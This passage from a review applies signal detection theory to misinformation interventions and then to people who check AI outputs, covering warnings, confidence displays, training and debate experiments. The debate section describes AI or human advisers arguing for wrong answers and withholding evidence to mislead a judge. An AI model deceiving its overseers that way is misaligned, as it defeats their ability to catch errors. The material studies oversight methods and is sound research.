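Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that a rise in both hits and false alarms has two possible explanations. Players may see the same evidence as before but need less of it to judge an item false. Or they may keep the same criterion but see more signs of falsehood in everything, which shifts the distributions for true and false items towards stronger evidence. Both explanations predict the same hit and false-alarm rates, so signal detection analysis cannot distinguish between them.

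Players plausibly see more signs of falsehood, because real news also contains the techniques that the games teach. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an analysis that found highly polarized coverage of COVID-19 in reputable American newspapers, and polarization is one of the six techniques in *Bad News*. A player could learn to recognize polarizing language perfectly and still be no better at telling true news from false.

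The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An instruction or feedback about false alarms might correct players who have only become stricter, but players who now read emotional or polarizing language as a sign of falsehood need a better cue.

### New experiments

The re-analysis could use only the items the games' developers had chosen. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, ran a preregistered experiment with a large set of headlines from the internet. They randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. One played *Bad News*, one practised sorting true and false headlines with immediate feedback, one did the same practice as a game, and one did nothing. Everyone then rated headlines they had not seen before.

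AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, and the Bayes factor gave very strong evidence for no difference. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small gain. *Bad News* did not make people more skeptical in this experiment either, so the shift in bias may also depend on which items researchers use.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham et al., 2023) tested 353 Canadian undergraduates. After playing the game, the students were more inclined to judge posts false, but their ability to tell true posts from false ones changed little, if at all.

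In one study from India, Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people before and after they played *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the data and found a substantial improvement, with AUC rising by 0.45 standard deviations. But the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the scores may have risen because the second set was easier.

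Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines, but swapped the two sets for half the participants. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and bias did not change significantly. A study of this size would very probably have detected a gain of 0.45, though not a very small one. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so the order does not fully explain the original result.

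Hoes and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern about widely used interventions in general, which, according to their paper's title, "reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism". In a newsletter article about the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes the result as people becoming more skeptical in general without getting better at telling true information from false. He gives it particular weight because Hoes and colleagues collected their own data.

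### The case that inoculation works

The strongest evidence for inoculation comes from *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and covered videos as well as games. Both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more inclined to reject everything.

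This analysis is stronger than the earlier one because it covers many more experiments and its hierarchical model estimates sensitivity and bias for all participants together, which helps when each person has judged only a few true items. Stafford notes that the researchers preregistered the work and published their data and code. In their plot, the ROC curve for people who received inoculation lies above the control group's curve along its whole length, so the advantage does not depend on how readily people reject items.

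The two analyses' findings on discernment are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a small average gain in discernment in the groups that played the games, but could not distinguish it from the gain in the control groups. A larger analysis could detect an effect that theirs was too imprecise to show.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear increase in skepticism, while Simchon and colleagues found none. The difference may come from the wider range of interventions in the later analysis, since the earlier one included no videos, or from the items in the added experiments.

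Other evidence suggests that inoculation need not make people doubt true statements. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that focused on accuracy made people slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at recognizing false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It did not meaningfully change how people judged true statements or false statements that supported climate action.

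### Whether one research group's data are enough

Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. He suggests that the false items might contain clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood. People could then learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging the news they see elsewhere.

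In most of the early *Bad News* experiments, researchers wrote the false items themselves, basing each one on a technique from the game, and took the true items from real news. The technique was therefore a reliable sign of falsehood in the test. A player who learned to recognize it would show a real increase in d′ on those items. Whether she would also do better on ordinary news depends on how often true stories use the same technique.

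Signal detection analysis cannot resolve that question, because it measures only how well people separate the items they were given. Adding participants does not help either, just as it did not help with the videos in the lie-detection experiment.

The same objection applies to the re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which used data from the same research group. It does not apply to the experiment with internet headlines or to the one by Graham and colleagues, neither of which found a clear gain in discernment. But those experiments were small, and researchers who were already critical of the games ran the one with internet headlines.

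The most defensible conclusion is that inoculation can help people recognize the techniques it teaches, at least in test items that use them. The evidence that it helps people tell true news from false in general is weaker. An independent team could settle much of the dispute with a large randomized experiment using many real headlines, half of them true and half false.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation improves discernment. Only 12 of the studies reported how well people distinguished credible from false information, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the total sample suggests. Seabrooke and colleagues add that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news in the studies included in both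 this meta-analysis and the ROC re-analysis.

### Feedback after the game

Leder and colleagues accepted that the games might make people unduly skeptical and tried to correct this with a feedback exercise. After playing, people rated headlines, named the manipulation technique each one used, if any, and then learned whether they were right. Some of the headlines were real, so players also found out when they had rejected something true.

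In two randomized experiments, with 191 and 321 participants, everyone played *Bad News* but only some received feedback. A week later, those who received feedback were more accurate about both false and real news. If participants had made true-or-false decisions, this result would rule out a mere criterion shift, meaning a general change in how readily they call news true. But the main outcome was the difference between average ratings of real and false news, which can also increase when people use the ends of the scale more. The feedback may have encouraged more extreme ratings, because it counted any rating on the correct side of the midpoint as right.

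Four further experiments surveyed 4,418 players inside *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. Feedback again improved discernment, mainly because players became better at recognizing real news. Leder and colleagues report that signal detection analysis confirmed this. But they did not assign players at random. The versions with and without feedback ran at different times, so their players may have differed in other ways.

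Seabrooke and colleagues list ROC results for three of these experiments, and the gains were modest. In the largest, with 2,558 players, AUC rose by 0.06 standard deviations among people who received feedback and fell by a nonsignificant 0.05 among people who only played the game. Bias towards judging items false rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. In another experiment, with 882 players, AUC rose by 0.19 and people became slightly more willing to accept items.

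In the largest experiment, feedback therefore did more to limit players' skepticism than to help them tell true items from false ones. This is still useful because less skeptical players reject fewer true items.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, in which practice with feedback did not help, but the feedback differed. Leder and colleagues told people which technique a headline used and tested whether they could recognize those techniques in other posts. The participants who sorted internet headlines for Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues learned only whether each answer was right. They had to work out for themselves what distinguished true headlines from false ones, and there may have been no simple pattern to find.

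### Prompts, media literacy and incentives

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, compared several other ways to help people judge news in a signal detection analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. The table gives its findings. The sample sizes are for the main analysis and come from the supplement.

| Intervention | People | Sensitivity | Readiness to judge items false |
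|---|---|---|---|
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | rose | no significant change |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | no gain | rose |
| Inoculation | 729 | no gain | rose |
| Writing letters to older people | 1,458 | no gain | rose |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | 1,150 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Teaching people about their biases | 377 | no significant change | no significant change |
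| Feedback | 57 | no significant change | no significant change |

Financial incentives were the only intervention that improved discernment. This suggests that some people can tell true news from false better than their usual answers indicate, and will do so if they have a reason to make the effort. An intervention can therefore raise d′ by motivating people to try harder, even if it teaches them nothing new.

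The results for feedback and inoculation deserve much less weight. Only 57 people received feedback alone, too few to rule out a useful gain. The inoculation group was far smaller than the sample Simchon and colleagues analyzed, and their analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

How the researchers converted ratings into decisions may also have affected the results. On scales with an odd number of points, they treated midpoint ratings as missing, then excluded participants with missing values. They lost about 28% of participants overall. The *Bad News* tests used a seven-point scale, so a single rating of 4 could exclude a participant. The people who remained were probably surer of their judgments than those they excluded.

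The preprint also reports that discernment improved three to four weeks after the interventions. But in its supplement, the 0.18 gain in sensitivity at four weeks appears to belong to the control group, which is the reference for the other estimates. The corresponding change in the inoculation group was 0.22 lower. Practice or easier items could explain an improvement that also appears without any intervention.

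The choice of measure may change the conclusion about media literacy training. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, found that training improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations but reduced belief in misinformation by only 0.27. Discernment in this field usually means a difference between average ratings, not sensitivity. The signal detection preprint found only that people became readier to judge items false, though it covered fewer people and may have included different kinds of training.

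Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, whose registered plan described rating differences as the field's most popular measure, are carrying out another signal detection analysis. They calculate the change in d′ and c for each experiment from the original data and combine the results. Their presentation of interim results, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), listed 13 experiments on media literacy, labels that mark stories as true or false, suppressing emotions while reading, and banners that highlight the source. The four media literacy experiments included about two thirds of the roughly 18,700 participants. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was not yet clear whether these interventions improve discrimination, only increase skepticism, or work better in some forms than in others.

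*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) explains why more skepticism could do harm. It combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations on average, but they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. The typical participant already leaned towards doubt, so an intervention that increased it would push them further towards the mistake they already made more often, which was doubting true news.

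### From news to AI outputs

The lesson about famous true stories also applies to trials of AI oversight. If the good outputs in a test are obviously right, a warning can make overseers doubt everything else without producing any false alarms. Researchers can check for this before the trial by measuring how readily people accept the good outputs without help. If people accept nearly all of them with complete confidence, the test needs good outputs that are less obviously right.

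The dispute over the games also suggests a way to check the content of a training course. Suppose a course teaches overseers that vague wording is a sign of error. If 40% of wrong outputs and 35% of right ones contain vague wording, an overseer who rejected outputs on that basis alone would have a d′ of only 0.13. If only 10% of right outputs contained it, her d′ would be 1.03. Before teaching the cue, the course's designers can count how often it appears in a sample of right and wrong outputs. The sample should come from the system that overseers will check, since a sign that works for invented errors may be useless for real ones.

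Feedback should cover good outputs as well as bad ones. An overseer who learns only about the errors she missed has a reason to reject more outputs, but no way to tell when she is rejecting too many. The experiments by Leder and colleagues support giving both kinds of feedback, although the participants were not checking AI outputs.

Practice may work better for AI-generated material than for news if the material contains consistent signs that people can learn. Seabrooke and colleagues report that examples with feedback markedly improved people's ability to distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones, even though similar practice had failed with headlines. But an overseer usually knows that an AI produced the output and has to decide whether it is correct. The signs that something is AI-generated may not help with that decision.

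Overseers of AI may also err in a different direction from news readers. News readers lean towards rejecting, but people in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues leaned towards accepting and let through more than half of the wrong moves, even when they saw precise descriptions. For overseers like these, a lower criterion could improve decisions even if discernment stayed the same, depending on the base rate and the harm from each kind of mistake.

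Overseers can also often check the work they are judging, which participants in headline experiments had little opportunity to do. People rating a headline's reliability rely mostly on how it reads and what they already know. An overseer can run a piece of code, open a cited source or repeat a calculation. Incentives or instructions that lead overseers to check could therefore raise sensitivity more than they do for headlines, if overseers have the time and know how to check.

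The content of inoculation is the part least likely to transfer to AI oversight. Inoculation teaches people to resist manipulation by recognizing techniques such as fearmongering and conspiracy theories, but a wrong tax rate or a missing condition in code involves none of these. Training for overseers has to start with the mistakes the AI system makes.

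## Warnings, uncertainty displays and training for people who check AI

A company that wants its staff to catch more AI errors can put a warning beside every output, mark the parts where the AI system's confidence is low, or train the staff. Few experiments on these interventions report d′ and c, but several publish enough data to calculate them.

### Three interventions compared

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions in a randomized experiment with 400 people. Their reliance ratio can rise simply because people become more suspicious. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again.

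One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer with a request to verify the advice because the system might lack information about their situation. A third group saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on the words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group read advice that included the argument for an answer but left out the answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

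The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Bo and colleagues did not report d′ or c, so the values here come from applying the formulas to their published rates.

| | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
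| Answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

The disclaimer increased the number of errors caught less than the other two interventions did. But it was the only one that led people to reject more bad advice and less good advice, which looks like a gain in sensitivity (d′). Highlighting led people to reject more of both. It lowered the criterion (c) by 0.41 and raised d′ by only 0.10, so it mostly shifted the criterion. Leaving the answer implicit lowered c almost as much and may have raised d′ a little.

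The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. The published accuracy figures imply that each group made about 120 judgments of bad advice and 50 of good advice. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the disclaimer's gain of 0.44 would include zero, running from about −0.15 to 1.04. The evidence for the criterion shift from highlighting is stronger, since its interval of −0.70 to −0.12 excludes zero.

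There were also only two logic questions, with two good and two bad pieces of advice in total. If the disclaimer's effect on the z-score of rejection varied between pieces of advice with a standard deviation of 0.5, the change in d′ would have a standard error of at least 0.5, which is larger than the gain.

The benefit did not appear in the estimation task. People can move part of the way towards an AI system's number, so Bo and colleagues used three thresholds for counting advice as followed. When people had to move more than halfway, d′ was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it, while c fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which is almost a pure criterion shift. d′ was higher with the disclaimer at the loosest threshold (0.57 against 0.30) and the strictest (0.53 against 0.39), but the reliance ratio did not differ significantly at any threshold.

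Leaving the answer implicit did worst here. At the middle threshold, people rejected 55% of both the good and the bad advice, so d′ was zero. They had to finish a calculation to learn what the AI system recommended, and Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think it was worth the effort.

### Warnings that appear on every output

A disclaimer on every output gives no information about which outputs are bad, but a warning on only some of them can. Suppose a tax system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a warning appears only on the 200 about foreign income, which include 30 of the errors. An answer with the warning then has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5% for one without it. A reviewer who rejected every answer with the warning and accepted the rest would have a d′ of 1.17 without reading any of the answers. If the warning appeared on all 1,000 answers,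 the reviewer could only tell that each had a 5% chance of being wrong.

A uniform warning can raise sensitivity only by changing what the overseer does, such as by prompting her to check a source. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three things that many studies conflate: skepticism (recognizing that a response may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can also check a response and still miss the error. In signal detection terms, skepticism without verification lowers the criterion, and sensitivity rises only when checking gives different results for good and bad outputs.

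There is little sign that the disclaimer in the logic task made people check the advice more. Bo and colleagues measured how long people spent on the advice relative to the original question. People who saw the disclaimer took about as long as those who saw only the advice, while people given either of the other two interventions took significantly longer. People who saw the disclaimer may still have used the same time more carefully. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could check only by rereading and reasoning.

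In an experiment with far more judgments per person, telling people to be skeptical had almost no effect. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people either decide whether pictures were real or AI-generated or sort images of abstract shapes into two types. Each person judged 216 images alone and, in a later session, 216 with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that the system was good but made some errors. They also told half the participants to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors, and decide for themselves when to follow the advice.

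The totals in the paper give the following results, with d′ and c again calculated from the rates.

| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Skeptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

These rates count any final answer that differed from the advice as a rejection. Peters and Scharlau themselves measured how well people classified the images and how much the advice improved their performance. Advice improved d′ by an average of 0.89 with the neutral instruction and 0.85 with the skeptical one. Participants given the skeptical instruction gained slightly less from correct advice, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could have been due to chance. Only one of the four sub-experiments showed the benefit the researchers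 had expected.

The instruction came only at the start, and Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning that stays on the screen might work better. Their results also show that experiencing errors need not have a lasting effect on decisions. Midway through the second session, the accuracy of the advice fell from 90% to 75%, then to 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%. People reported less trust after the decline and did not regain it, but their d′ for classifying images was about 2.0 both before and after the bad stretch. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that people had become warier.

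Warnings sometimes don't even change how readily people accept AI advice (the criterion). In a randomized trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students each chose between two possible diagnoses in three cases. After each choice, they saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

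Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly wrong and d′ can't be calculated from the results. The trial measured only how readily students accepted advice. Students already refused it about 85% of the time, so a warning had little room to make them more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis that runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without the notice.

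Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. They find information about where an AI system tends to fail more promising. In one set of experiments, descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three domains. Source citations, which make checking easier, also reduced reliance on wrong answers. But only one of the 18 studies in the review's main table used signal detection measures as its outcome. Most of the rest measured reliance, so not all of them show whether people resisted bad outputs in particular or all outputs alike.

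### How much a confidence display can add

An AI system's stated confidence varies between outputs, so unlike a uniform warning, it can help an overseer tell good outputs from bad. It helps only to the extent that the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as an AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

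Metacognitive sensitivity is different from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. A system that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. A system that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a user who had learned the pattern could spot every error. Developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but this doesn't change the AUC because the scores stay in the same order.

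Li and Steyvers modelled how much a person could gain from such confidence scores. They assume that the scores, after a mathematical transformation, form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The curves lie d standard deviations apart. An ideal user follows the AI system whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer. If she is right with probability h and the system with probability a, her final accuracy is:

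accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Φ(r) is the share of the system's right answers that fall below her cut-off, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula therefore covers the cases in which she keeps her own answer, and the last part covers those in which she correctly follows the system.

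The researchers tested the model's predictions with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person then saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI systems, assigned at random, and could revise their own answer. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
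|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, more informative confidence led to better final answers. People did nearly as well as the model's ideal user. The system in the last row was the least accurate, but it helped people more than the three 66% systems with lower AUCs did, because people could tell when to ignore it.

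These conditions favoured a confidence display. Participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how reliable a given confidence score was. Overseers at work often learn about an error late or never. Participants could also often do the task unaided. Under the model, a person whose own answers are almost always wrong should follow the AI system whatever its confidence, so the display would not improve her final answers. She could still use it to decide which outputs to send to a colleague.

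For an overseer who accepts or rejects outputs, the confidence score is a second source of evidence. If it is independent of her own evidence and she weighs the two optimally, her combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared d′ values. An overseer with a d′ of 1.09 would reach 1.48 with a confidence display that has an AUC of 0.76, and 2.05 with one that has an AUC of 0.89. An AUC of 0.50 would leave her at 1.09. In practice she will gain less if she and the AI system find the same outputs difficult, because the score then partly duplicates her own evidence.

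The colour highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues may have failed because it carried little information about whether the answer was right. It marked words to which the model had given a low probability, but a word can have a low probability because the sentence could be phrased in several ways, even when the answer it supports is right. The researchers had also manipulated which answer the model recommended, so the highlighting did not necessarily reflect how likely that answer was to be wrong. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, doubts based on the model's own uncertainty also failed to improve discrimination, while doubts placed on moves known to be wrong were associated with a higher d′. Before adding a display, a developer can calculate the AUC of its scores on outputs of known quality, without recruiting human participants.

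People may also use confidence in ways that the model of an ideal user does not predict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector on a scale from "surely a lie" to "surely true", and participants answered on the same scale. The more confidently the detector called an account a lie, the further people's answers moved away from its verdict.

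This pattern is partly arithmetic. A verdict at the end of the scale leaves more room to disagree than one near the middle, so even people who mostly ignored the detector would differ more from its confident verdicts. But arithmetic alone would not explain why the gap grew with the detector's confidence only when it judged a statement to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues connect this to the negative social consequences of accusing someone of lying and to people's tendency to assume honesty. Both would affect the criterion, because they make people want stronger evidence before they call something a lie.

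The paper's title calls these rejections incorrect, and people would have done better by following the detector. When the detector was right 89% of the time, people who saw its verdicts had an AUC of 0.76 for telling lies from truths, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. However, the researchers assigned its confidence levels at random, so high-confidence accusations were no more reliable than low-confidence ones. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would have made good use of confidence levels that reflected accuracy.

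### An AI-literacy workshop

Unlike a warning, training can teach overseers what a faulty output looks like. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. It explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and students practised judging responses and improving prompts. Two days later, the 76 students who attended and a control group of 40 each worked on six science problems with a chatbot.

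Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Rejecting an incomplete prompt counts as a hit here, and rejecting a complete one counts as a false alarm. At this stage, students were checking the chatbot's input rather than its output.

| | Control group | Workshop group |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
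| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Average d′ | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts, while the groups did not differ significantly on complete ones. This pattern does not establish that the workshop made students more discerning, because one change can be significant and the other not without the two changes differing significantly from each other. The interaction, which tests that difference directly, was not significant (p = 0.23), and neither was the difference in d′ (p = 0.15). With three prompts of each kind per student, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain in discernment.

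Clerc and colleagues also report that response bias, measured by β, did not differ between the groups. The criterion may still have shifted, because β stays close to 1 when d′ is small. β calculated from the group rates was 1.27 in the control group and 1.24 in the workshop group, but c was lower in the workshop group (0.35 versus 0.62). The results are therefore consistent with the workshop making students more willing to reject prompts and possibly also improving their judgment.

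The evidence for discernment is better at the next step, when students judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, and this gap was significantly larger in the workshop group (interaction p = 0.012). However, the comparison includes only the prompts that students had accepted. The workshop group had replaced more of the incomplete ones, so the two groups were not judging quite the same mix of answers.

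After accepting an incomplete prompt, the workshop group asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. The workshop group therefore checked more where checking was needed. But the paper doesn't report the same rates for complete prompts, so the students may have started asking more questions whether or not the prompt was complete.

False alarms also seem to have hurt the workshop group's answers less. When control students replaced a complete prompt, their answers scored about 4 points lower on a 20-point scale than when they accepted one. Workshop students showed no such drop, perhaps because they had learned to write a usable replacement. Rejecting a good output does less harm when the overseer can produce another good one.

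The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. Clerc and colleagues also excluded 27 students who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The results are a reason to run a larger randomized trial, but they don't show whether the habits last beyond two days.

### Training to detect fakes and lies

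Researchers have more experience training people to recognize AI-generated faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes an online experiment with 184 people, randomly assigned to a short training session or none. Trained participants were on average 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the control group. They had become better at recognizing synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones.

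Hits and false alarms therefore both rose. A lower criterion alone can raise accuracy by a few points, so the result does not show that sensitivity improved.

The face training with feedback that Seabrooke and colleagues describe had clearer results. The difference may come from the training or from the images, since people who practice on one generator's images can learn only the flaws it produces. A course built on one generation of image models may therefore be of little use for the next.

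An employer could also choose people who are already good at the task. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites an experiment with super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. They detected synthetic faces better than other participants, and their confidence matched their accuracy. But another experiment, with deepfake videos, found no such advantage, so people who are good at one visual task may not be good at a similar one.

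In lie detection, accuracy depends heavily on having a valid cue. Loconte and colleagues summarize decades of research in which untrained people did about as well as chance, and police officers and other experienced judges did not do significantly better. Methods based on tested cues, such as how detailed a statement is, can bring accuracy to around 70%. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, that would be a d′ of about 1.05. Experience alone may fail to help because people who judge lies at work seldom learn whether they were right.

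A higher d′ after a course does not prove that the cues it taught are valid. In the data that Zloteanu and Vuorre analysed, even bogus training appeared to raise d′, perhaps because any training makes people pay more attention.

Phishing drills, in which an employer sends staff mock scam emails and counts how many click, have the same flaw as tests made up only of bad outputs. A fall in clicks could mean that staff recognize fraud better or that they have begun to distrust email in general. To tell which, the employer would also have to count how many genuine messages staff report or ignore before and after the training.

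### Trials with professionals

Pharmacists who check filled medicine bottles do work very similar to an AI overseer's. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had 30 licensed pharmacists compare images of filled bottles with reference images. Each made 100 decisions alone and 100 with an AI system that recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. Half of the pharmacists also saw a plot of how certain the system was. Of the 100 bottles checked with AI, 24 contained the wrong drug. The system rejected 22 of those and 16 of the 76 correct ones, for a d′ of 2.19.

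This design could have shown whether the plot improved the pharmacists' discernment, but Kim and colleagues analysed the pharmacists' trust in the system instead. With the plot, trust rose more after the system approved a correct drug and fell more after it approved a wrong one. The pharmacists rated their trust after learning whether the bottle was correct, so the ratings do not show that they had noticed the errors themselves. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of such models in a similar mock task and included decisions among the outcomes.

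Bad AI advice can mislead physicians even after substantial training. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy program worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave half of them error-free suggestions and the other half suggestions with serious planted errors. The second group had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Since everyone had taken the program, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

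No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a warning or a training course to people who check AI outputs professionally and reported both the errors they caught and the good outputs they rejected. The closest evidence comes from students and online participants, who had little expertise in the tasks and few ways to check the advice. Professionals may gain more from a prompt to check because they know where to look, or less because they already check as much as their time allows.

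## Debate and arguments for both sides

Debate changes what the overseer sees, unlike warnings and training, which are meant to change the overseer herself. In these experiments, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and the human overseer, called the judge, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

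The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An adviser who argues alone for a wrong answer can leave out the fact that contradicts it, and a judge who doesn't know that fact cannot tell it is missing. An opponent with the same information as the adviser can point it out. The judge should then see more evidence of a fault when the answer is wrong, but no more than before when it is right, because the opponent has no real flaw to expose. The two humps move apart and sensitivity rises. But if opponents can make right answers look just as doubtful, debate will only make judges more skeptical of right and wrong answers alike.

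### Debates with human advisers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the advisers to see how debate might work once AI systems argue well. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

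The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge talked to a single adviser who had a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the right answer. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as debaters, so judges could receive the same amount of argument per round in both formats.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer won 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

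The judges' mistakes suggest that opponents did some of what Irving and colleagues had hoped. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but doesn't always succeed. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other.

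*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but had language models as advisers. Software picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

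Earlier experiments with one or two turns of debate found no significant benefit. Judges in those experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges may have relied on what they read in that time instead of on the debaters.

### What a forced choice measures

A judge cannot improve her score in a debate by becoming more suspicious of everything, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. Psychologists call this a forced choice. The judge compares the two arguments and picks the answer whose argument shows less evidence of a fault. She doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough to reject an answer, although she may still favour whichever argument comes first.

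Sensitivity in a forced choice is:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

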